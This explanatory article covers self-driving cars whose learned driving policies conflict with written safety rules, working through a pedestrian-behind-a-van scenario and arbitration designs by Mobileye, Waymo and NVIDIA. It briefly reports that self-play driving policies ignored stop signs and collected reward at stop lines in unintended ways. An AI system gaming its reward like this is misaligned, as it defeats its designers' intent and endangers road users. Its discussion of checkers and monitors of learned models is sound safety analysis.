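# When a self-driving car's learned behaviour conflicts with its safety rules

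## What is in conflict when a learned driver and a safety rule disagree?

A self-driving car can drive without a human at the controls, on some or all roads. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the driving. These systems increasingly choose the car's movements using models trained on driving data or in simulation, and most developers surround those models with written rules, such as keeping a set distance from pedestrians or not crossing certain lines. The model's choice usually satisfies the rules. A conflict arises when it does not, or when the rules cannot all be satisfied at once, and the car may then have a second or two to respond.

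### From sensors to a trajectory

An automated driving system works in a loop. Cameras, and on many cars radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), collect data about the surroundings. Perception software uses the data to identify things such as vans, cyclists and lane markings, and to estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where the moving objects will go. A planner then computes a trajectory, which is the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, and a controller converts the start of it into steering and brake commands. A fraction of a second later, new data arrive and the planner computes a new trajectory, so the car drives only the start of each one.

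In the older, modular design, each of these steps is a separate program. End-to-end driving replaces them with a model that developers train as a whole, from sensor input to trajectory or steering. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, generates a short written rationale, and outputs 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, each with two coordinates and a heading.

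NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output in road tests. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on making such models faster, reports about 704 milliseconds per trajectory for the first Alpamayo model, and 155 after the speed-up. Whatever explains the gap between 99 and 704 milliseconds, it matters on the road, because a car at 80 km/h travels 2.2 m in the shorter time and almost 16 m in the longer.

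### How a learned policy gets its behaviour

The learned policy is the trained model that turns what the car perceives into a proposed movement. Developers produce it mainly through imitation learning or reinforcement learning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines imitation learning as learning by matching the actions of an expert, usually a human driver. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its output as close as possible to what the driver did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by acting, normally in simulation. Each action earns a numerical reward or penalty, and training adjusts the model to raise the total over time.

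Both methods have characteristic weaknesses. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that a policy trained by imitation drifts, because a small error puts the car somewhere the human driver never was, where the model has no example to copy and makes a larger error next. Dangerous moments are also rare in the recordings, so the model has few examples of the situations that matter most. Reinforcement learning can supply the missing experience, but it needs a reward that combines safety, comfort, progress and legality into a single number, and if that number is a little wrong, the policy learns the wrong behaviour.

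*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, entirely by self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among one another with no human examples. In scenarios built to test them, the cars almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions. But they also ignored stop signs, relied too heavily on other vehicles giving way, and collected reward at traffic-light stop lines in ways the designers had not intended.

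Many developers combine the two methods, training first by imitation and then refining with reinforcement learning. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has changed the balance between them. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers and now trains its system on the fleet's own driverless miles and on rewards and penalties in simulation.

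Neither method stores "do not cross a solid line" in the model as a rule that someone could look up. When the policy stays behind the line, it does so because that matched the recordings or earned reward. This is usually good enough, and may be very good in familiar traffic, but it gives no guarantee in scenes that training never covered.

### What goes into an explicit rule

An explicit rule is a requirement that people have written down in a form the software can test. It needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, and a condition for when it applies. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 varied rules. The car breaks the top-ranked rule when the gap between it and any pedestrian or cyclist drops below a base value of 0.5 m. Much lower-ranked rules limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³ and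 sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². Two rules only compare the car's path with that of a recorded drive, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement. Two more, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no movement of the car can break.

These rules come from physics, traffic law and the developer's own requirements. No car can disobey physics, but the software can reject a trajectory that needs more grip than the tyres have, before the car tries to follow it and slides. Traffic law covers speed limits, rights of way and lane markings, in language that legislators wrote for human readers. The developer's requirements include comfort limits, extra margins, and the limits of the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather and hours for which the developer built the system.

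In practice, the origins of these rules overlap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, caps horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers. This comfort limit is legally binding, but under the same paragraph of the regulation, an emergency may justify exceeding it.

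A checker applies rules to a proposed trajectory and accepts or rejects it, but does not drive the car. The arbitration layer decides which movement the car carries out when components disagree. Waymo, for example, runs a separate validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

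### A pedestrian, a van and a solid line

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 80 km/h on a two-way road with a solid centre line, towards a van that has broken down at the roadside. When the car is 32 m from the van, a pedestrian steps out from behind the van into the car's lane and stays there. An oncoming car, also travelling at 80 km/h, is 150 m away.

Suppose the automated car stays in its lane and brakes. Its speed is 22.22 m/s. Detection, decision and the build-up of brake pressure take 0.3 s, during which the car covers 22.22 × 0.3 = 6.67 m. That leaves 25.33 m for braking. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the speed v on reaching the pedestrian follows from the standard formula for constant braking:

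v² = 22.22² − 2 × 8 × 25.33 = 493.8 − 405.3 = 88.5

So the impact speed v is 9.4 m/s, or about 34 km/h, because the car needs 37.5 m to stop and has only 32 m. The braking figure is realistic for an emergency. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), a framework for combining planners, uses the same 8 m/s² for its emergency stop, and the simulations in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) used 9 m/s². The delay matters as much as the braking. If it were 0.7 s instead of 0.3 s, the impact speed would be about 55 km/h.

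The learned policy proposes to swerve across the line instead, which is defensible. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a "last point" for any speed, beyond which steering can no longer clear an obstacle. The car has not reached that point. After the delay, it has 1.14 s before it draws level with the pedestrian. Moving 2 m sideways in that time takes a lateral acceleration of at least 3.1 m/s², and rather more if the car must straighten up and return promptly. The tyres can deliver that on a road that allows braking at 8 m/s². The swerve would break the 3 m/s² limit in the catalogue of 25 rules, but few people would object.

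The oncoming car makes the swerve difficult. Swerving out and back takes 2.5 to 3 s from the first sight of the pedestrian. The two cars approach each other at 44.4 m/s, so they close 111 to 133 m of the original 150 m in that time. When the automated car is back in its lane, the cars are 39 to 17 m apart, or 0.9 to 0.4 s from meeting. The swerve narrowly works if every estimate is right and the oncoming driver does nothing unexpected.

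### Three kinds of conflict

Small changes to the numbers turn this scene into three different problems.

A slower car, travelling at 60 km/h, could brake to a stop in about 22 m, well short of the pedestrian. If the policy still proposed to swerve, the swerve would break the rule about the line without any benefit. The fault would lie in the policy rather than the rules. The remedy is to reject the proposal and use a fallback, which is a movement or second driving system kept ready for this purpose. Here the fallback is to brake in lane. If the policy keeps making such proposals, as the Tartu policies did at stop signs, its developers also have a training problem.

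At 80 km/h, with the oncoming car 150 m away, rejection no longer helps. One rule requires the car to keep clear of the pedestrian and another forbids it to cross the line, and the car cannot do both. More training would not solve this, because even a flawless policy would face the same conflict. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, either by ranking the rules or by writing an exception to one of them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that uses an exception. Its base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an added layer permits it, with caution, to get past a stalled vehicle. The van case is only partly comparable, because that exception covers an obstruction, not a pedestrian who appears with 1.4 s to spare.

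Rules can conflict in everyday driving. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several experts thought an automated car should cross a double yellow line to overtake a cyclist, because staying behind would confuse and frustrate other drivers and might itself be unsafe. More than two rules can also conflict at once, and *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about traffic rules, gives a method for building test cases in which up to five do.

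If the oncoming car is instead 100 m away, the swerve ends in a head-on collision, because the two cars close at least 111 m before the swerve is complete. Staying in lane means hitting the pedestrian at 34 km/h, and steering the other way means hitting the van. An exception allowing the car to cross the solid line does not help, because every available movement breaks a rule about collisions. The system needs a measure of how badly each movement breaks those rules. The 2019 emergency-braking simulations used an older, cruder approach. The car steers if braking cannot prevent the crash, and if steering cannot prevent it either, it brakes to slow down as much as possible.

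The better remedy is to slow down several seconds earlier. Had the car approached the van at 73 km/h or less, it could have stopped in time. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a planner can obey every rule within the few seconds it looks ahead and still steer into a position where it cannot avoid breaking one. The EU regulation calls for this kind of anticipation, and mentions pedestrians and cyclists hidden from view.

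There is no sharp border between a conflict of rules and a scene with no acceptable movement. With the oncoming car at 150 m, a developer who requires a full second of clearance would already judge the swerve unacceptable.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stop a car makes when it cannot continue its trip safely, for instance after a sensor failure or on leaving the conditions it was designed for. The EU regulation defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for new UN rules, under which the car should stop fully with the parking brake on, whether in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. UN drafters have also begun to use the term "mitigated risk condition", as in an amendment listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*.

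The manoeuvre that brings a car to a minimal risk condition is much gentler than an emergency stop. The EU text as adopted in 2022 sets a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², except after severe failures, and covers emergency braking and evasive steering under a separate heading. At 4 m/s² the car in the example would hit the pedestrian at 61 km/h. The minimal risk condition is the state the car should reach after the emergency, so it doesn't determine what the car should do in the two seconds before.

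### When the conflict is a perception error

The car has only estimates of the pedestrian, the 32 m and the 150 m, which all of this arithmetic treats as known. Le Large and colleagues note that their planner has to score trajectories from past observations and predictions, without access to the true state of the road. The same is true of any checker in a moving car.

If the "pedestrian" is a plastic sheet blowing out from behind the van, the pedestrian rule has been applied where there is no pedestrian, so there is no conflict to resolve. Engineers call it a false alarm when a checker rejects a movement that would have been safe, and phantom objects are an obvious cause. If the perception software instead misses a real pedestrian, the rule passes every trajectory and the system records no disagreement. The EU regulation includes false and missed detections among the hazards that can arise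 without a fault in the system.

In either case, the car needs better measurements, or a second set to compare with the first. Ranking the rules differently would not help, and retraining the planning part of the policy would not help much. Comparing measurements is harder with a pure end-to-end model, which may never produce a list of the objects it is responding to. Waymo's model explicitly outputs objects and road layout alongside its internal representations, and Waymo gives safety validation while driving as one reason for this.

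Even a modest error in estimating the oncoming car's speed can eliminate the gap. If that car is doing 100 km/h and the system has estimated 80, the two cars approach each other at 50 m/s. Together they cover 125 to 150 m during the swerve, and the upper end of that range is the entire gap.

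## Who has the last word, the learned driver or the rules?

In the van example, the learned policy proposes to swerve around the pedestrian, but a written rule forbids the car to cross the line. The outcome depends on how the developer has divided authority between them. A checker can reject the proposal, a switch can hand control to a second driving system, a selector can pick from several proposals, or a filter can correct the command before it reaches the steering and brakes. Many real systems combine these.

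### Veto, switch, selection and correction

With a veto, the learned policy drives until a checker rejects one of its trajectories, and the car then carries out a fallback. A checker that never allows the car to cross the solid line rejects the swerve, so the car brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian at 34 km/h. A checker that tests only for predicted collisions might allow the swerve, if its limits permit the narrow gap to the oncoming car.

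A switch hands the whole driving task to a second system, which has its own planner and sometimes its own perception. The second system works out its own response, which may even be the same swerve. The switching condition matters most because it determines which system's judgement applies in a given scene.

Selection needs several candidate trajectories. The arbitration layer discards those that fail a test and takes the best of the rest. In Mosaic, Le Large and colleagues disabled the safety checks inside each planner and added a single shared verifier before the selection step, so that the next best candidate replaces a rejected one. The selector can only choose from the trajectories the planners propose. If no planner proposes braking hard and moving half a metre sideways, the car will not do it, even if it would be a good idea.

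In correction, a safety filter changes a single unsafe command as little as possible to bring it within stated limits. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple, related method, a cap on the steering force of a lane-keeping assistant. The cap prevents the assistant from wrenching the car out of its lane and needs no perception. It is enough only because a human driver can deal with the milder errors that remain, and the paper points out that this arrangement fails once the driver is no longer a reliable backup.

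A filter can also do harm if it enforces too few rules. In the van example, a filter that enforced only the rule about the line would shrink the swerve until the car stayed in its lane. The car would then reach the pedestrian at almost 80 km/h, which is far worse than braking.

### From Simplex to doer and checker

Much of this goes back to Simplex, a control-system architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-wrote, describes its parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, with a safety controller as a backup. A simple decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the safety controller if that state nears an unsafe one. Aircraft stability control uses this design.

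*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that Simplex depends on engineers being able to determine, at design time, the states from which the safety controller can still take over successfully. The switch must happen while the machine is in one of those states.

The van example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the safety controller can only brake. The car cannot stop in time from 80 km/h, so it is outside the recoverable set from the moment the pedestrian appears. The decision module would have had to slow the car earlier, in case somebody was behind the van. A car that allowed for every hidden pedestrian would be very slow. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, makes the same point about a residential street lined with parked cars, where driving at the safest possible speed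 would block traffic, and no human drives that slowly.

Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had managed to build a safety controller covering everything a self-driving car must do without more or less replicating the car's driving software. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) avoids this problem in simulation. It pairs a learned driver with a rule-based planner that reads the true positions of all other road users from the simulator, a source that cars on real roads don't have.

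The doer/checker pattern requires less of the fallback. The doer is the full driving system, which may be a large model that nobody can verify. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a typical checker, which receives the car's state, the tracks of relevant objects and the proposed trajectory, and returns either "allow" or "intervene". If it returns "intervene", the fallback takes over. The pattern is attractive because testing a trajectory is usually easier than finding a good one, so developers can concentrate on proving that the checker and the fallback are sound.

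There is evidence that this works, at least in simulation. *SafetyNet* (2021) put a rule-based fallback layer around a planner trained on 300 hours of driving. Collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, while overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. Collisions also stayed near zero when the planner had much less training, which is a good sign for the layer but suggests that the system relied heavily on the rules when the planner was weak. One remaining failure involved a car close to the dividing line and an oncoming vehicle that suddenly changed speed. The swerve in the van example carries the same risk.

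Measuring how well a checker works is harder on the road, because once it intervenes, we can't see what would have happened without it. One way around this is to record simulated runs with the checker off and then replay them with it on.

*The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several of these architectures, identifies two weaknesses of a checker with its own model of the surroundings. The checker is prone to false alarms, and it can catch an error in the main system only if it doesn't make the same error at the same time. How often both go wrong together is the central question for all three company designs that follow.

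### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye's design starts from a majority vote. For example, when a car is following another, its camera, radar and lidar systems each decide whether it must brake hard, and the car does what at least two of them indicate. Voting works for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions such as where the lane runs, because the three systems can each give a different answer.

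*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, sets out a more general scheme. The Primary proposes an answer, the Guardian checks whether that answer is valid, and the Fallback produces its own answer. The car uses the Primary's answer if the Guardian accepts it, and otherwise uses the Fallback's, which nothing in the scheme checks. For driving as a whole, Mobileye describes both the Primary and the Fallback as self-driving systems that generate trajectories. For a yes-or-no question, the scheme gives the same result as an ordinary vote, because if the Primary and the Guardian disagree, the Fallback's answer must match one of theirs.

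Mobileye's theorem is that if each component fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of order ε². The proof is short. The car ends up with a wrong answer only in these cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong.

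Each case requires at least two components to fail. If the failures are independent, each case has a probability of at most ε², and the total is at most 3ε². For ε = 0.001, that is 3 in a million instead of 1 in a thousand. If all three components fail at exactly the rate ε, the exact total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote.

The theorem assumes that the Fallback is as reliable as the Primary, but many fallbacks are much less reliable. Törngren and colleagues note that stopping can be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, so a backup needs several manoeuvres. In the van example, a fallback that only brakes fails every time. Suppose the Primary and the Guardian each fail one time in a thousand, but the Fallback fails one time in ten. The car then goes wrong about 2 times in 10,000, nearly 70 times as often as the theorem's 3 in a million.

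Independent subsystems also need much less testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated that showing that a system makes no more than one dangerous perception mistake in a billion takes on the order of 10⁹ examples if engineers test it as a whole, but about 10⁵ if it consists of independent subsystems that they can test separately. The arithmetic is the same as before, since 3 × (10⁻⁵)² is well below 10⁻⁹. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that this reduces the driving data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

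BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. Normally, a Comfort Channel that combines data from all the sensors drives the car. If two or more of the separate camera, radar and lidar channels detect that a safety limit has been broken, the car switches to a fallback trajectory.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit with invented numbers. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A cautious estimate, which allows for the limited data, puts their failure rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. A two-out-of-three vote then fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. To show this by testing the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, which is 100 times as much data.

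### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

All of these savings disappear if the components tend to fail together. Suppose each of Mobileye's three components still fails once in a thousand times, but a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables all three at once. That cause then has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The remaining failures are independent, at 0.0009 per component, and the total becomes:

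0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² = 0.0001 + 0.0000024 ≈ 1.02 in 10,000

This is about 34 times the theorem's figure of 3 in a million. Better components would hardly help, because making the independent failures ten times rarer would reduce the total by only a little over 2%. The problem would show up only in a test that records how often the components fail together, because each one tested separately would still fail at its expected rate of 1 in a thousand.

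A common cause of failure can be as ordinary as the weather. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of two object detectors that each miss 15% of vehicles. Multiplying the rates suggests that both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time, but according to a footnote, the true figure depends on the weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

Weather can make two detectors miss the same vehicle more often than their average miss rates suggest. If each detector misses 5% of vehicles in clear air and 55% in fog, and it is foggy a fifth of the time, each misses 15% on average. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same vehicle 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.55² = 6.25% of the time. That is almost three times the 2.25% estimate from multiplying their average miss rates (0.15²).

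Rain can also affect seemingly unrelated parts of the car at the same time. Werling and colleagues point out that it shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

Developers know this and try to keep components independent. Mobileye has one perception subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and each builds a full model of the surroundings. Within each subsystem, it also uses different algorithms for the same job, such as recognising a vehicle by its appearance and locating it by triangulation. In BMW's example, engineers train the neural networks for the three sensor channels on separate datasets and check the training tools for errors that could affect all three.

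These measures surely help, but it is hard to say by how much. According to Törngren and colleagues, an aviation software standard discourages developers from relying mainly on several independently written versions of a program, because the benefit is hard to quantify. In its presentation, Mobileye states the theorem but gives no measurement of how often Primary, Guardian and Fallback fail together.

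The average failure rate also hides the conditions in which failures recur, such as fog. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) themselves argue that a developer must eliminate unreasonable risks as well as achieve a low overall failure rate.

### Is Waymo's checker independent of its driver?

In a Waymo car, a validation layer can veto the path that the learned driver proposes. The company's August 2026 account calls it an "independent onboard validation layer" and a "hard backstop" for any proposed path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. In the same passage, Waymo says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The check on the learned driver is therefore itself partly learned, rather than just a set of written rules.

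Building a checker this way makes sense because it can calculate whether a trajectory exceeds the grip of the tyres, but whether the trajectory breaks traffic law often depends on what the scene means. For example, a police officer's hand signal can override a red light, and a few lines of code will not recognise the signal reliably.

An AI-based checker can make the kinds of mistake it is there to catch. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar. That is a fair argument for having a checker, but it counts equally against basing the checker on AI. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends to the industry favour a company with its long head start.

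The validation layer may well be independent in the sense that it is separate software, with a different task and different training. But the arithmetic of the previous pages depends on whether it goes wrong in the same scenes as the driver, and Waymo's own description gives some reason to think that it could. In December 2025, Waymo explained that one component of its foundation model, the World Decoder, predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for the car, and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The smaller models that run in the car mirror this structure. At least some of what the validation layer uses therefore seems to come from the model that proposed the trajectory.

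If the shared model fails to detect a pedestrian, both the planner and the validation layer could therefore miss that person. The layer would probably do better when perception is right but the planner chooses badly, for example by swerving unnecessarily at 60 km/h. Waymo has not published whether the layer also has a separate view of the road, perhaps from raw lidar data, and this is the most important missing fact about it.

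Bansal and colleagues chose the opposite approach. Their safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. It detects obstacles with a conventional algorithm that checks whether something is there without identifying it. They reason that a car must not hit an object, whatever it is, and that a neural network that detects and classifies objects in one step can miss an obstacle it cannot classify confidently. In simulation, with Baidu's Apollo software as the main driver, the layer protected the car from obstacles that Apollo missed, within limits that the researchers could state in advance.

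Such a checker has much less in common with a learned driver, so the two are less likely to fail at the same time. But it does not account for hand signals or solid lines. A developer could use both kinds, with a simple check for obstacles beneath an AI-based check for traffic law. Waymo's description of its layer does not rule out a similar arrangement.

Waymo also does not disclose how often the layer intervenes, how many of those interventions are false alarms, or what the car does after a rejection. The last omission matters a great deal in the van example, where braking alone is not enough. The gap dates back to at least 2018, when Törngren and colleagues reviewed the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo and found plenty about duplicated systems but little detail on how the companies resolved disagreements between them.

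### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA's design switches between two complete driving systems, or stacks. Chief executive Jensen Huang described it in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). One stack runs the end-to-end model Alpamayo. The other is a classical stack that engineers built to be fully traceable, which Huang said took some six or seven years. Both run at the same time, and a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. If the evaluator is confident that Alpamayo can handle the scene safely, Alpamayo drives. If not, control goes back to the classical stack, which Huang called a "simpler, safer guardrail system".

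The switch in this description depends on confidence, not compliance with rules, so a confident model can still propose to cross a solid line. A confident model can also be wrong, particularly in scenes unlike its training data, where its estimate of its own reliability is least trustworthy. How well the switch works therefore depends heavily on where the evaluator gets its measure of confidence, which Huang did not explain.

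*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists monitors researchers have tried, which detect unfamiliar inputs, examine a model's internal activity, or compare a planned trajectory with the predicted motion of other road users. Its own method tests whether a model's trajectory matches the manoeuvre the model has just described in words. That could suit Alpamayo, which generates such descriptions, but it would not catch a model that misread the scene, because the trajectory could still match the mistaken description.

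The other difficulty is that the evaluator is most likely to lack confidence, and so switch to the classical stack, when a scene is unfamiliar. Yet NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo as able to supply the reasoning that "long-tail driving requires", meaning driving in rare situations. If learned models are better in those situations, the design seems to give the hardest cases to the weaker driver.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) argues for giving the rules the last word. It describes a car whose main perception uses AI and whose backup does not. Because the backup isn't trained on examples, it can keep the car safe in situations the AI has never encountered. This is convincing for basic tasks. For example, a lidar-based obstacle detector can detect an overturned trailer as a solid object, whether or not any dataset contains one.

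The case for giving the rules the last word is less convincing when safety depends on understanding the scene. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, with the lanes beside it physically clear. A planner that only looks for free space could drive past the flames, while a model with wider knowledge can recognise a reason to turn around. Like learned models, classical rules can fail in unfamiliar situations, because engineers can only write them for situations they have thought of.

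The objection is therefore serious if NVIDIA expects the classical stack to continue the trip through a strange scene. The stack is a reasonable choice if it only has to slow down, keep clear of obstacles and stop somewhere sensible. It also needs time to respond, and it has 1.4 s if the handover begins when the pedestrian steps out from behind the van.

In June 2026, NVIDIA described other safeguards in Halos OS, its safety software for robotaxis, including deterministic, rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also refers to "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo. Neither description explains what happens if these functions and the evaluator conflict, for instance if Alpamayo assigns high confidence to a swerve but the emergency braking function triggers a stop. NVIDIA has not published the evaluator's threshold, how often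 it switches, or how the classical stack performs in the scenes it receives.

For now, a person can overrule both stacks. NVIDIA describes the system in the CLA as level 2 driver assistance, which means a human must supervise it constantly and be ready to take over. In the van example, that driver would have the same 1.4 s, not much longer than an attentive person needs to notice the danger and start braking. NVIDIA offers the same dual-stack software for level 4 vehicles, which drive without a human on standby, so the software alone would choose between the stacks.

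## How does a written rule become a limit on the car's movement?

Software cannot test a rule such as "keep a safe distance", because the rule gives no number and whether a distance is safe depends on what the other car does next. Engineers make the rule testable by assuming how hard each car can brake and how quickly it responds. With these assumptions, the car can check the rule using only quantities it can measure now, and a safety filter can use the result to limit the throttle, brakes and steering.

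### From a sentence to an inequality

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of such tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced it in 2017, in the same Mobileye paper that argues for independent subsystems. It starts from five rules of careful driving:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you can take.
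4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

To formalise the first rule, the paper considers a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may still be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes more gently. The minimum safe gap d is the distance at which the two cars just avoid touching:

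d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

- v is the speed of the rear car, and w is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- b is the lowest rate at which the rear car then brakes.
- B is the highest rate at which the front car brakes.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, d is zero.

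Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s). The response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. Then:

d = 6.94 + 0.25 + 27.71 − 12.06 ≈ 22.8 m

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. After the response time, it brakes at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition that the software can check immediately, paired with a response that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition holds. This suits a checker because it needs only current information.

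The proof for car-following checks the gap between the cars at only two moments, the start and when both cars have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of them as long as b is smaller than B. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that this fails when the rear car has better brakes than the front car. The rear car can then hit the front car while both are still braking, even though its calculated stopping point is safely behind. They added a second formula for that case. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported their work.

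The fifth rule seems to favour swerving around the pedestrian behind the van. Mobileye explains that if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must veer into the next lane, even against the lane rules, provided this does not cause a different collision. But RSS also sets a safe gap between cars driving towards each other, found by adding the distances both need to stop. For two cars at 80 km/h, with the same values as above and both braking at 4 m/s², that gap is about 158 m. The oncoming car is closer than this, at 150 m away at the start and about 86 m away when the automated car draws level with the pedestrian.

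The swerve is dangerous by that formula, although it can narrowly succeed. The formula tests whether both cars could stop, but the swerve relies on the automated car getting back into its own lane. So whether the fifth rule permits the swerve depends on the software's assumptions about the next two seconds.

### The assumptions behind the number

The 22.8 m safe gap depends heavily on b, the braking rate that the developer assumes for the rear car. If the developer assumes 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls from 27.71 to 18.47 m and the safe gap shrinks by 40% to 13.6 m for the same cars on the same road.

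Hasuo defines b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Koopman and colleagues define it as the least braking the car is capable of. A developer can choose a comfort limit, but the car's capability depends on its tyres, its brakes and the road surface.

The front car's braking rate is even harder to determine, because the rear car cannot inspect the other car's brakes. *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a presentation by Mobileye vice president Weast, lists braking rates for six models, from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. All six exceed the 8 m/s² assumed above.

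A rear car 22.8 m behind the Porsche could still avoid the collision by braking at about 4.8 m/s² instead of 4. At a gap of 13.6 m it would need 7.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a good road. A low value for b therefore also protects against a mistake about B, and a developer who raises b to make the car drive less cautiously loses some of that protection.

The range of safe gaps is much wider when it includes bad roads. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 90 km/h under different braking assumptions. The gaps ranged from 1.4 m, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 m, for a rear car on ice behind one that stops almost at once. On a dry road, a 727 m gap would be unacceptably long.

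Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the values are assumptions. They note that if B were unlimited, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. This is sensible, but it means the formula alone does not determine how cautious a car should be.

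### What IEEE 2846 requires

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions a developer makes about other road users. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition includes a front car braking hard, but not one that stops instantly because a comet has hit it, which is Hasuo's example of a case RSS leaves out.

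The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in a set of common scenarios. When the car follows another road user, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for that road user. When a pedestrian is crossing, the list includes the pedestrian's speed and response time. The standard does not specify values for the limits or pass or fail criteria for the scenarios. IEEE (2024) later added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate the values.

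It is hard to choose the top speed a car should assume for pedestrians. In its literature review, the working group found top speeds ranging from 1.8 m/s in a walking experiment to 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers. Someone standing 2 m from the lane could step into it after 1.1 s at the lower speed and after 0.16 s at the higher one. A car that always allowed for the higher speed could hardly drive past a pavement with people on it.

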